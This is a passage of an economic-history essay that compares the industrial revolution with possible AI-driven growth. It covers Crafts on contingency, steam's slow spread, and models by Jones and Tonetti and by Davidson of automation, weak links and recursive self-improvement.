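The Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the American president, borrowed Pomeranz's title for its January 2026 paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*. The council asks whether AI could pull the leading countries away from the rest, as industry did. It reports estimates that AI could raise output by 1% to more than 45%. At the low end, Acemoglu expects a gain of 0.9% to 1.6% in the United States over ten years. At the high end, a Bank for International Settlements working paper estimates an American gain of 20% to 45% over the same length of time.

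The "more than 45%" figure is an annual growth rate from a 2001 model by Robin Hanson in which machines can do every human task. After a decade, a total gain of 45% leaves the economy 1.45 times as large as it would otherwise have been, while annual growth of 45% makes it 41 times as large as when it started. The council's economists mention the difference in a note to their table, and they exclude AI that can do every task from their analysis. Without Hanson's figure, their range contains only level effects and no explosive growth.

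They also argue that AI investment added to American output at an annual rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025. This doesn't rule out the lowest estimates, because building a data centre adds to output in the year of construction, whether or not the computers inside later make anybody more productive. Carollo and colleagues found that AI's effect on productivity was still small in mid-2026.

The report is openly political. It gives American AI dominance as the Trump administration's aim and ends by presenting the president's policies on deregulation, investment and energy as the way to achieve it. It also notes that the economies of the members of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, grew by 2.5% a year, against 1.1% for the G7 group of rich economies. But those figures run from late 2022 to the third quarter of 2025, and the partnership began in December 2025, so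 it can't have caused the difference. Outside economists were more cautious. In Nextgov's *Trump policies are helping ensure the US leads in global AI revolution* (2026), Susan Aaronson of George Washington University warns that AI could produce too much manufacturing capacity, fewer factory jobs and social instability.

The White House report borrows Pomeranz's title but not his explanation. He attributed the divergence to the location of coal and the conquest of the Americas, neither of which resembles a technological lead that good policy can preserve. If his account is the right guide, control of chips and electricity matters more than having the best model. The American lead in models is small in any case. The report cites a Microsoft finding that seven countries have a model among the world's top 200, and that Israel, the furthest behind of the seven, trails the United States by only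 11 months.

The council cites a more specific argument for divergence, a 2022 model by Cristian Alonso and colleagues. In this model, if AI mainly replaces unskilled workers, poor countries lose the advantage of cheap labour and investment moves to rich ones. This could happen even if every country had the same access to AI.

### What moves more easily than coal

Coal was heavy and was used up when burned, so it often made sense to build factories near mines. AI models and their output can be sent over the internet, so a company in Kenya can use a data centre in Finland, or download a published model and run its own copy. A country can therefore benefit from AI without having its own computing capacity, but it needs reliable electricity and internet connections, and the owners of computing capacity elsewhere must be willing to sell access.

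Energy supply is also easier to expand than it was before 1750. Wrigley's ceiling existed because plants capture very little of the sunlight that reaches them. A typical solar panel turns about 20% of the light it receives into electricity, at least 40 times the share that plants capture. Countries with little sun can build other kinds of power station or import fuel.

Mokyr's reasoning about Ireland suggests that expensive electricity would be a minor handicap. If electricity made up a tenth of the cost of running an AI system, a figure chosen only for illustration, doubling its price would raise the total cost by 10%. If the efficiency of AI algorithms triples each year, as in the estimates of AI's self-improvement discussed earlier, about a month of progress would offset that increase.

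A shortage is more serious than a high price, because a company that can't get chips or a grid connection has to wait. Clark and Jacks's calculation has a similar limit, since Baltic timber could have replaced the amount of coal used in 1800 more easily than the amount used in the 1860s. If growth reached 30% a year, demand could double before anyone finished a new power line or chip factory, so supply would fall behind unless investors started building well in advance.

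### Whether growth jumps, or only where

Geography is more likely to affect where and how quickly AI raises growth than whether it does. A scarce input could prevent growth from rising anywhere only if its worldwide supply were fixed, as the yearly growth of plants nearly was before coal. Production of chips and electricity is slow to expand, but it can expand in many places.

The history of coal also suggests that an early advantage can fade. When coal was used only for heat, wood was cheaper in most of continental Europe. Once steam engines could drive machinery, other countries had a reason to adopt coal. Wrigley finds that the advantage Britain had built up over the previous two centuries disappeared rapidly between the mid-nineteenth century and 1914.

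Taiwan is the main exception, because a war there could interrupt the supply of advanced chips to every country at once. Other countries could eventually build replacement factories, so a war would probably delay AI's effect on world growth by some years. Even without a war, the countries that own the chips and data centres could collect much of the income from AI and deny access to others, as the United States already does by restricting chip exports to China.

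## Was the industrial revolution bound to happen?

Historians explain Britain's lead by its wages, coal, craftsmen or Parliament, and all these explanations assume that Britain led for a reason. Crafts argued in *Industrial Revolution in England and France* (1975 working paper, published 1977) that this assumption is unsafe, because invention depends partly on luck and a country with worse prospects can still industrialize first. He concluded that nobody can answer the question "why was England first?"

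### One match, one result

Crafts took the decisive events to be the invention of Hargreaves's spinning jenny and Arkwright's water frame, as other historians had. Imagine a statistical equation for when a country makes those inventions:

date = a + b₁ · X₁ + b₂ · X₂ + … + e

The Xs are conditions such as wages or literacy, each b measures how far a condition moves the date, and e is luck. To estimate the equation, we would need many countries that industrialised independently. Only Britain did, because every later country could copy it, so we can't separate luck from conditions. Some features of the British economy that historians praise may have held it back.

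Crafts compared the problem to a football match in the 1932–33 FA Cup, in which Walsall, a third-division club, beat Arsenal 2–0. The result doesn't prove that Walsall would have won most of a long series. A good journalist could still explain how Walsall won on the day, and Crafts thought historians could do the same for Britain.

We can judge a football team by its many matches, but the first industrial revolution happened only once. The nearest substitute is to compare Britain and France beforehand. In figures that Crafts took from Rostow, income per person rose by 27% in France and 29% in Britain between 1700 and 1780. France used more cotton in 1780, 11 million pounds against Britain's 7.4 million, but it had almost three times as many people, so the average Briton used about twice as much. French inventors came close to building Hargreaves's spinning jenny at least twice in the 1740s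 and 1750s. The figures support Crafts's view that the two economies were similar better on growth rates than on levels.

Crafts added that one lucky early invention makes the next more likely, so Britain's clear lead in 1790 doesn't show that it had better prospects in 1740. France's slower progress afterwards is poor evidence too, because French firms faced established British competitors and long wars.

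Allen in effect replies that prices explain Britain's lead without appealing to luck. Crafts argued only that industrializing first does not prove Britain's conditions were better, not that luck explained everything.

### Where it happened and whether it happened

Crafts separated the question "why England?" from "why the eighteenth century?" He thought one could have argued in 1700 that someone was almost certain to make the decisive inventions by 1800, even if chance determined where.

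A hypothetical example shows how both can be true. If, starting in 1700, Britain had a 2% chance each year of making the inventions, France 1% and the rest of Europe 1%, Britain would have about an even chance of being first.

| Case | Chance that somebody succeeds by 1800 | By 1900 |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 98% | over 99.9% |
| Without Britain | 87% | 98% |
| Without Britain, if the others' chances were 100 times smaller | 2% | 4% |

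Britain's wages or coal might explain why it was twice as likely as France to industrialize first. That would be a good explanation of who came first, and it would be compatible with a general model of rising growth, because without Britain the industrial revolution would probably have happened elsewhere a few decades later. The local explanation contradicts the general model only in the last row, where no other place would have industrialized without Britain.

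Broadberry (2011) notes that theorists and historians still disagree over whether to study the world or particular countries, and over how much to attribute to contingency. Some of this disagreement disappears once each side states which question it is answering.

Crafts gave no estimate for his near-certainty, and we can observe only one world, just as we can observe only one Britain. The sociologist Robert Merton, whom he cites, found many cases of scientists independently making the same discovery, which suggests that few inventions depend on one person. But Merton also pointed to discoveries made generations or centuries after their ingredients were available.

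The jenny looks like one of those late discoveries. It needed no new science, and on Crafts's later figures it would have been profitable in 1650. If the yearly chance of inventing it had been 4% from that date, as in the example, the chance of it not appearing until the 1760s would have been about 1%. So either the yearly chance was much lower than 4%, and success by 1800 was far from certain, or it rose during the eighteenth century. Luck alone therefore doesn't explain the eighteenth-century timing. Something had to raise the odds, such as the growing markets, populations and stocks of knowledge in the general models.

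The sociologist Jack Goldstone, in *Thoughts On The Industrial Revolution*, is less sure that another country would have industrialized without Britain. He credits Britain's lead to the habit of experimenting with instruments, which spread from scientists such as Robert Boyle to craftsmen and manufacturers. Most continental scholars preferred René Descartes's mathematical deductions. He imagines two histories without the British experimenters. In one, continental scientists correct Descartes's errors themselves and industry follows a century later. In the other, experiment remains a low-status activity and is never applied to industry. He says we can't know which is more likely.

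His best evidence for the gloomier history concerns waterwheels. Smeaton's experiments showed in the 1750s which design worked best, while mathematicians on the continent were analysing the flow of water on paper. French engineers made no significant improvement of their own until the late 1820s. But in other fields, French inventors developed chlorine bleaching, a process for making soda from salt, a paper-making machine and Jacquard's automatic loom between 1785 and 1805. That record makes a delay more plausible than permanent stagnation, although by then the French also had British successes to imitate.

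### Growth that faded

Growth can also speed up and then stop. Under the Song dynasty (960–1279), China had paper money, a large trade in printed books and ironworks that burned coal. The historian Robert Hartwell used tax records to estimate that China produced about 125,000 tons of iron in 1078, twice what Britain made in 1780 on the figures Crafts used. Later historians have questioned his estimate. Invaders from the north captured the capital and the main iron-making region in 1127, and the Mongols later conquered the rest. China did not industrialise in the centuries that followed. In *Accounting for the Great Divergence*, Broadberry finds a strong downward trend in income per person under the Qing dynasty, which took power in 1644.

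The Dutch Republic is harder for contingent accounts to explain. In the seventeenth century it had high wages, cheap peat for fuel, secure property and some of Europe's best scientists. Goldstone puts its combined growth in population and income at no more than 1% a year between 1630 and 1730. After that it stagnated at a high level of income. Dutch universities taught Newton's physics until the 1720s, and the country's experimental research faded in the following decade. The conditions historians cite to explain Britain's industrialization were evidently not enough to keep growth going.

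British growth looked only a little better at first. Goldstone gives rates of 1.7% a year from 1780 to 1831 and 2.4% from 1831 to 1873. An observer in 1800 would have had little reason to think Britain's growth would turn out differently from the Dutch Republic's.

If the industrial revolution was contingent, these episodes were failed attempts, and Britain's could have failed too. The general models allow another reading, in which growth can fade in every country and still accelerate worldwide, provided that knowledge survives a region's decline and another place can use it. As Italy declined, the Netherlands and Britain overtook it, and Britain borrowed Dutch methods of farming, drainage and finance. Chinese knowledge of clocks and iron spread less well, so the transfer of knowledge within Europe was not guaranteed.

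### Models that combine the loop with local conditions

In some economic models, growth tends to rise for general reasons, but local conditions affect when this happens or how likely it is. Jones (2001), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, starts with the feedback loop between people and ideas and adds the share of society's income that goes to inventors. A higher share draws more people into research. In Jones's simulations, the rise in that share was arguably the most important single factor in the transition to modern growth. This connects the general model to North and Weingast's concern with property rights. But for most earlier centuries there are no records of what inventors earned, so the finding depends heavily on the model.

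In Kremer's simple equation, the number of years until growth becomes infinite is one divided by the current growth rate. At 0.05% a year, that is 2,000 years. If better rewards doubled the number of inventors, growth would double to 0.1% and the wait would fall to 1,000 years. Institutions that improved those rewards could thus bring the date forward by a millennium, but growth would become infinite either way.

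*Why England?* (Voigtländer and Voth 2006) tests Crafts's suggestion about France by adding luck to a model of farming and manufacturing. In the model, good harvests leave people with money to spend on manufactured goods. Manufacturers then install more machines, and workers who use machines find ways to improve them. Population growth works against this by leaving less land and fewer machines per person. In England, women married late, and later still in bad times, which kept population growth down and incomes up.

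Voigtländer and Voth ran the model 1,000 times for each country, from 1700 to 1850, with random harvests. Actual English growth was in the upper half of the simulated outcomes, partly because of good harvests in the 1740s. France had less than a one-in-four chance of moving into manufacturing faster than Britain. China almost never came close. Voigtländer and Voth then changed English conditions one at a time.

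| Simulated England | Growth of income per person, % a year | Share of workers in manufacturing in 1850 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual conditions | 0.34 | 49% |
| No poor relief | 0.33 | 48% |
| Chinese starting income | 0.13 | 28% |
| Chinese birth rates | −0.15 | 5% |

Birth rates matter most in these results, but the Chinese figure is extreme. Voigtländer and Voth assumed that births would expand China's population by 4% a year if nobody starved, based on fertility just before China's modern fall in births. The historians James Lee and Wang Feng argue that married couples in earlier China had fewer children than European couples, which would improve China's odds. Luck in the model also comes from the weather, whereas Crafts meant luck in invention. Adding random inventions would probably widen the range of outcomes and help countries with low odds.

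Desmet and Parente (2009) argue in *The Evolution of Markets and the Revolution of Industry* that innovation starts only when the market reaches a critical size. In a larger market, more firms sell similar goods, so customers switch more readily and firms can't charge much above cost. Each firm then has to sell more to cover its fixed costs, and larger firms gain more from cutting the cost of each item. For example, a £300 process that cuts production costs by a tenth saves £100 for a firm that spends £1,000 on production, but £500 for one that spends £5,000.

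The model is set to match England before 1700 and after 1950, and it reproduces the timing of the take-off between those dates. In the model, small changes in conditions cause long delays. Lowering initial farm productivity by 10% delays the take-off by 250 years, and raising the cost of running a firm by 25% delays it by 175. Raising the cost of innovation by 25%, as worse laws might, delays it by 550 years. The delays are long because farm productivity grew by only 0.038% a year before industrialization, and at that rate it takes 250 years to make up a 10% loss.

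The delay lasts for ever if the population stops growing before the market reaches its critical size, because no firm then finds innovation worthwhile. Desmet and Parente call this an industrialisation trap. But they modelled England in isolation. A trapped country could still import better methods from abroad, so the trap threatens global growth only if the whole world is caught in it. The location of people and firms may matter too. In a related model, the economist Alex Trew finds that England's uneven geography was critical to whether and when industry took off.

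### What chance could decide about AI

This work was not about AI, so what follows is an inference from it. Many companies, and several governments, are trying to automate research. Suppose ten groups each have a 10% chance of succeeding in a given year, independently of one another. The chance that at least one succeeds is 65%, and it falls only to 61% if one group gives up. Luck could easily decide which group wins. Historians would then look for the cause in the winner's culture or its country's laws, and Crafts's warning would apply to them too.

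Luck would also affect when explosive growth begins, but probably by much less than it affected growth before 1800. In Desmet and Parente's model of England, a 10% setback delayed the industrial revolution by 250 years because the economy was improving so slowly. If the effective computing power available for AI grows tenfold a year, as *From AGI to ASI* estimates, a 10% setback in computing power would cause a delay of about two weeks, and even a tenfold setback would cause a delay of only one year. Setbacks in law or public trust could last longer, since neither improves nearly as fast.

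Chance could decide whether growth rises at all only under stronger assumptions, such as that the competitors can all fail together. The ten groups above were independent, but real ones use similar methods and depend on the same few chip factories. An accident serious enough to unite the American and Chinese governments behind a ban might stop them all. If growth fails to rise because research gets harder too quickly, chance would have little to do with it, and the number of competitors would hardly matter because they would all meet the same limit.

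Luck matters more if the economy is close to the threshold for acceleration, r + d = 1. If r is 0.3 and d is 0.9, growth accelerates strongly, and a bad decade only delays it. If d is 0.72, growth would barely accelerate, and a rule that reserved a few more tasks for humans could lower d to 0.68, where the acceleration fades. The economy could then stagnate after a promising start, as the Dutch economy did.

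A delay could also become permanent if the world's population shrank in the meantime. Fewer people would mean fewer researchers and smaller markets, so the world could fall into something like Desmet and Parente's trap before AI was good enough to replace the missing inventors. This would require a very long delay, because the United Nations expects the population to keep growing until the 2080s.

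The remaining route is for the winner to stop everyone else. Crafts's point that early luck improves later odds applies especially to AI, because a company or government with the first automated researchers could use them to extend its lead. A government that controlled most of the world's advanced chips might also do better than Britain did at keeping rivals out. If it then restricted automated research, to protect its position or out of fear of the consequences, no competitor could overrule it, and the accident of who came first would have decided whether growth rose.

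## Why did the new machines raise growth so slowly, and would AI be faster?

The gains from automating research may take a long time to reach the rest of the economy. Crafts estimates that steam contributed most to British productivity growth about a century after James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769.

| Period | Total rise in output per worker due to steam, % | The same rise, % a year |
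|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.4 | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.6 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 4.1 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 8.5 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 13.2 | 0.31 |

At these rates, steam made British workers only about 1% more productive over the seventy years to 1830, and about 13% more productive over the next forty. In 1830 British steam engines supplied about 165,000 horsepower, roughly one horsepower for every hundred people, and until then industry got more of its power from water than from steam.

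Cotton machines spread sooner, but mill owners took decades to use them well. The economists Réka Juhász, Mara Squicciarini and Nico Voigtländer compared French cotton-spinning mills around 1800 with those around 1840. The early mills all had machines, but some produced far more per worker than others. The gap was wider than in papermaking and metalworking, where new techniques did not require owners to move workers from their homes into factories. Few cotton mill owners knew how to lay out a mill or supervise its workers, so they learned by trial and error. Over about forty years, newcomers copied the layouts that worked and the worst mills disappeared, which accounted for most of the industry's later gain in output per worker.

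### Why the effect stayed small

The new machines were used in only a small part of the economy. Textiles, metals and machine-making employed just 13.4% of British workers even in 1851, fewer than domestic service and distribution. If productivity in those trades had risen by 3% a year and nothing else had changed, output per worker across the economy would have risen by only about 0.4% a year. Apart from transport, most services hardly changed.

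The early machines were also poor. Low-pressure steam engines burned so much coal that few firms wanted them, and most users did not switch to high-pressure engines until the second half of the nineteenth century. Crafts adds that the price of steam power fell slowly because engineers did not understand the science of the engine well. Firms also bought little machinery, and investment in equipment was only 1.3% of national output between 1801 and 1831.

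Even within cotton, weaving became fast half a century after spinning did, and it held the industry back in the meantime. Cheap machine-spun yarn still had to be woven into cloth, and for decades hand weavers did most of that work. Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom in 1785, but early versions worked badly. The journalist Edward Baines, writing in 1835, estimated that Britain had 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 100,000 in 1833.

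### Weak links in a modern economy

Charles Jones, who developed semi-endogenous growth theory, has built a model around such bottlenecks with his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), output depends on many tasks:

Y = [Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the amounts of each task the economy performs, and σ measures how easily one task can stand in for another. If σ is below 1, every task is a weak link, and even an infinite amount of one leaves total output finite. When σ is one half, the formula works like adding up the time each task takes. Suppose a consultant spends an hour researching each report and an hour writing it. If a machine did the research instantly, the consultant could produce twice as many reports, but further improvements in research would not increase that number.

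Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. Their best evidence for a low value comes from computers. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share of income would have risen sharply as it became cheaper. Instead, computers' share of American business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer today has 100 million times more transistors than one person could use in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times more productive. They still have to do other work, such as deciding which hypothesis to test.

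In the model, either a machine or a worker can do each task, and firms choose whichever costs less. To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and judge, decade by decade, how far machines had taken them over. By this measure, American businesses had automated about a third of their tasks by 1950 and 81% by 2023.

Switching to a machine adds nothing to productivity at first, because a firm switches when a machine and a worker cost the same for the task. The gain comes later, because machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers at the tasks they do. If firms had automated no more tasks after 1950 but their existing machines had improved just as quickly, American business productivity would have grown 87% less by 2023. Machines would have kept getting better at the same third of tasks, but workers'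 slower improvement at the rest would have limited growth.

That estimate is fragile. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a February talk by Jones and Tonetti, puts automation's share of past growth at around half. The result also relies heavily on ChatGPT's judgements. If firms automated tasks half as fast as it estimated, the minimum lead of machines over workers falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and automation may have mattered much less.

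### What would perfect software add?

Jones and Tonetti use the same formula to ask what would happen if AI did some tasks infinitely well and nothing else changed. If those tasks now account for a share s of output, then

new output / old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of the American economy. If σ is one half, infinitely good software multiplies output by 1/0.98, a gain of about 2%. The table also covers all the work people do on computers, which Jones and Tonetti take to be half of labour's income, or a third of output.

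| σ | Gain from perfect software | Gain from perfect computer work of every kind |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.3 (their preferred value) | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

All these gains are level effects and are very sensitive to σ, for which the evidence is indirect. Most studies measure how easily machines replace workers, which Jones and Tonetti treat as an upper limit on how easily one task replaces another. Estimates run from about 0.3 to 0.7, so the data do not rule out the larger gains in the table.

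The 2% share may be too low because it covers only the software publishing industry, and banks, shops and carmakers write a lot of their own programs. But doubling the share would raise the gain only to about 4%. More importantly, the calculation leaves out research, such as using perfect software to design better chips, medicines or robots. It therefore shows that AI would add little by making today's software cheaper, but doesn't estimate how much AI would add by inventing things.

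### Growth that speeds up slowly

In Jones and Tonetti's full model, the economy spends part of its output on research. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks in both factories and laboratories, and the extra output funds more research. The model assumes that ideas get harder to find at about the rate Bloom and colleagues measured, which corresponds to a return to research, r, of a third.

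The model has two versions. In the first, machines keep improving as they have in American business since 1950. Annual growth in income per person rises from 2% now to only 2.5% in 2075, and average income in 2060 is just 13% higher than it would have been with steady growth. In the second, machines of every kind improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than workers. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060.

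Jones and Tonetti also vary what happens to the last few tasks. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which they assume people improve at their work. If machines can do everything, growth explodes. In the slower version, output looks the same in both cases for the next 75 years, so people in the first decades could not use it to tell which was coming.

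The threshold between ordinary and explosive growth depends on a quantity that Jones and Tonetti call Φ, which plays the same part as r + d did earlier. Growth explodes if Φ exceeds 1. Measured roughly from current data,

Φ = (improvement of workers + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / growth of output

where the automation rate is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. For American business that is 1.7%, so Φ is (0.5 + 1.7/0.7) / 3, or almost exactly 1. For the computer industry the rate is about 4%, and Φ is about 2.

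By this formula, growth eventually explodes if the automation rate exceeds 1.75% a year, which is only slightly above the historical rate. A small error in the data would therefore change the prediction. If σ were 0.5 instead of 0.3, the threshold would fall to 1.25%, and the ordinary American rate of automation would already be enough for an eventual explosion. This makes the model's answer to whether growth would explode hard to trust. Its finding that the explosion would be slow is more reliable, since growth takes about four decades to explode even when Φ is 2.

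### A model in which AI research runs ahead

Davidson and colleagues reach a very different date. In their simulation, AI takes over all software research and only 5% of research in other fields, and growth becomes infinite within six years. A loop confined to software needs a return to research above 1 to accelerate. But they argue that fields also help one another, so the whole network can accelerate even when no single field could alone.

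Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1% faster progress in software leads to 0.8% more progress in software and 0.5% more in chips in the next round. Likewise, 1% faster progress in chips leads to 0.2% more in chips and 0.5% more in software. Neither field can sustain its growth on its own, because 0.8 and 0.2 are both below 1. If both start with growth of 10%, they develop like this.

| Round | Software, connected | Chips, connected | Software, alone | Chips, alone |
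|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 13% | 7% | 8% | 2% |
| 3 | 13.9% | 7.9% | 6.4% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 15.1% | 8.5% | 5.1% | 0.1% |

For two fields like these, growth accelerates if the product of the two links between them exceeds the product of the amounts by which each field's own feedback falls short of 1. Here the first product is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, and the second is 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16, so growth accelerates. For many fields, Davidson and colleagues put all the links in a grid of numbers and calculate its dominant eigenvalue, the factor by which growth eventually multiplies in each round. Growth accelerates if that factor is above 1.

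Their network also includes an economic loop, in which better technology raises output and the extra output funds more research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* applies the same method to AI and finds that this loop adds to the others. Companies earn money from better AI and spend it on chips for training and experiments, which lead to better AI. This loop can work inside one company long before national output changes, because investors and customers already pay for new data centres.

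Six years to infinity should not be taken literally, and nobody in this field seems to do so. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that faster-than-exponential growth need not become infinite at any date. Whether it does depends on how long each AI system takes to help build its successor. If these cycles last 12 months, then 6, then 3, and keep halving, infinitely many fit into two years. If no cycle can be shorter than a month, only a finite number fit into any period, and capability stays finite however large each improvement is. Training a model, running experiments and building chips all take time, so the cycle probably has a minimum length. Growth could still become extremely fast before cycles became that short.

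### Where the two models part

Both models include a feedback loop and assume that ideas get harder to find. They differ most on whether research can be automated ahead of everything else. Jones and Tonetti assume that research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so firms automate laboratories at the same rate as care homes and building sites. Davidson and colleagues treat software research as a separate field and start with AI doing all of it, which leaves no human weak links in the part of the economy that improves fastest.

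Neither assumption matches the present. AI companies have automated their own work much faster than care homes have, so automation is not advancing at the same pace in research as in the rest of the economy. But people still do some of the research at AI companies, and the simulation's six years begin only once people do none of the software research.

The models also draw on different histories. Jones and Tonetti use data on American industries that end in 2017 or 2023, while Davidson and colleagues use recent trends in AI. The choice matters because Davidson and colleagues find that their result holds despite bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough. The table shows how long the share of tasks still done by people would take to fall from 19%, Jones and Tonetti's figure for 2023, to 3%.

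| Share of remaining tasks automated each year | Basis | Years from 19% to 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | American business since 1950 | 109 |
| 4.2% | Computer industry, 1987–2017 | 44 |
| 30% | Invented for comparison | 6 |

AI would have to automate tasks about 18 times as fast as American business has since 1950 to remove the weak links from the whole economy in six years. Removing them from software research alone would be much easier, but the effect on the wider economy would depend on how much progress in software speeds up research on chips, robots and medicine. If it speeds up that research, the slow sectors could advance without waiting for their own researchers. If it has little effect, output could hardly grow even if software improved enormously.

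*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) examines weak links of this second kind. In its model, AI learns from data that each task generates, and what it learns from a core of tasks such as coding spills over to the rest. If little spills over, AI improves more slowly in the other sectors and automates them later. Stronger links within the core can even delay automation elsewhere. If the model is right, explosive progress in coding is, by itself, poor evidence that the rest of the economy will soon follow.

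### How close is AI research to feeding itself?

The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement, published in September 2026, sets the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration at a 15% gain in research productivity for each extra point on an index of AI capability. Anthropic's best public models gained about 16 points on that index between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. In a survey for the launch of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's own staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain.

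The fourfold figure is almost certainly too high, because people tend to overrate how much AI helps them. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, surveyed technical workers and found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would be only about 4% per point. But the calculation leaves out the newest models, and the gain per point seems to be rising. Engineers at Anthropic merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company also compared its models' choices about what to try next in AI research with those of its staff. Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models released in 2025.

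*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October 2026, applies the idea of weak links to AI research itself. It examines whether progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of researchers and chips, even if people always did some of the research. For that to happen, AI has to take over more research tasks (capability) and do more work on each chip (efficiency). The paper estimates how many times each doubles when total research effort doubles, after allowing for the difficulty of finding ideas. Both numbers have to exceed 1 for acceleration to sustain itself. The estimate is 3.45 for capability (95% range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (95% range 0.45 to 2.52). Because the efficiency estimate is so close to 1, acceleration sustains itself in 49% of the paper's simulations.

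The odds that acceleration would sustain itself are about even, and they depend largely on how fast AI algorithms become more efficient, which researchers have not measured precisely. In the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, acceleration never sustains itself, while in the fifth with the fastest it does so 85% of the time. Published estimates of efficiency gains range from 1.5 times a year for small models to 10 times a year for the whole process of building a model. AI companies could settle much of this uncertainty by publishing how much computing power they use to train each model. The simulations also leave out the chips needed for experiments and training, and that need might stop an acceleration that the simulations allow.

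### Little of this shows in output yet

AI has had much less effect on official economic figures than on AI companies. American output grew by 2.8% in 2024, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis. That is slightly under 2% per person, close to the average of the past 150 years. In Jones and Tonetti's faster version, income per person should already be growing by more than 4% a year. In mid-2026, Federal Reserve economists still found that AI had only a small effect on productivity.

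Firms report much the same. For a 2026 paper, Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years, but on average they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. That is nearly 0.5% a year, slightly more than steam contributed in its best two decades. If the executives are right, AI will reach steam's peak contribution within a few years of its commercial launch, whereas steam took a century, but growth will still be far from explosive.

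None of this rules out a later explosion in growth. In the slower version of Jones and Tonetti's model, growth looks ordinary for decades even if it eventually explodes. But the figures are evidence against the view that AI research has already sped up growth across the economy.

### What forecasters expect

Newer runs of the Jones and Tonetti model produce slightly faster growth. In a talk in May 2026, also called *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones showed growth rising from 2% to 3% a year over several generations if past patterns continue. If every kind of machine improves as computer chips have, growth reaches 13%. Jones concluded that growth could explode, but slowly, citing self-driving cars, which have taken more than twenty years to develop since a robot car first won the American defence department's desert race in 2005. Jones still thinks AI will change the world much more between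 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

Bayesian Investor, a blogger who heard Jones speak, replied in July 2026 that growth would reach at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's faster run. The blogger expects general-purpose robots to match typical workers around 2030, after which energy and materials, rather than labour, would limit growth. This is one amateur's view, and it depends almost entirely on the claim about robots. The criticism of the data is sound, though, because figures that end in 2017 or 2023 cannot show whether recent AI has broken the historical trend.

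Other forecasts concern AI research rather than output. In August 2025 METR asked AI experts and people with strong forecasting records how likely it was that effective computing power for AI would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median answer was 20% among the experts and 8% among the forecasters. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. Anthropic would profit from such a system, but Clark also sees unpublished results.

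Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's 2023 forecast covers a much longer period. They thought explosive growth this century was about as likely as not if AI could do most or all jobs, but their forecast leaves open when such AI will arrive. Growth also explodes in Jones's model once machines can do every task.

Clark's forecast and Jones's view that growth would speed up slowly could both be right. Even if an AI system built its successor in 2028, AI would still have to change hospitals, farms and building sites before world output grew by 30% a year.

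### Does AI share the causes of the slow start?

Steam's slow start counts against Rostow's take-off and any theory in which one invention transforms an economy within a generation. It fits Hansen and Prescott's model, where factories begin as a tiny share of production and take about a century to replace farms, and Hanson's growth modes, where a fast-growing sector is at first too small to affect total growth. It also fits Allen and Mokyr, who both stress the decades of small improvements that follow a breakthrough. But it does not help much in choosing among these theories, because it shows how new technology spreads rather than what made growth rise in the first place.

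The new machines raised growth slowly partly because the early ones were poor, and this cause applies least to AI. It took 120 years to cut the coal use of pumping engines fifteenfold. At the published rates of progress in AI algorithms, a fifteenfold gain in efficiency would take between one and seven years. Users can also get better software over the internet, while a mill owner had to buy and install a better engine.

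AI companies and software publishers make up a few per cent of the economy, much as cotton and iron did in the industrial revolution. But unlike a spinning machine, which did one task, AI could in principle do any work that people do on a computer, which is about a third of output. The remaining physical work would hold back overall growth for longer, unless AI research also made robots cheap and capable.

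AI most closely resembles the early machines in how much firms must reorganise to use it. The French mills had the machines by 1800 but needed another forty years to learn how to run a factory. Firms that buy AI today face similar problems, such as which decisions to delegate, how to check the results and what to do with staff whose tasks have gone. Faster algorithms don't solve these problems. Local opposition can also slow the supply of computing power. At least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after residents objected.

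AI could shorten the learning because, unlike a spinning machine, it can help redesign the work it takes over. The French evidence suggests that the speed also depends on which firms do the learning. Change may take decades if old firms have to adapt, but it could come much sooner if new firms build their work around AI from the start and take customers from the old ones, as the better mills did.
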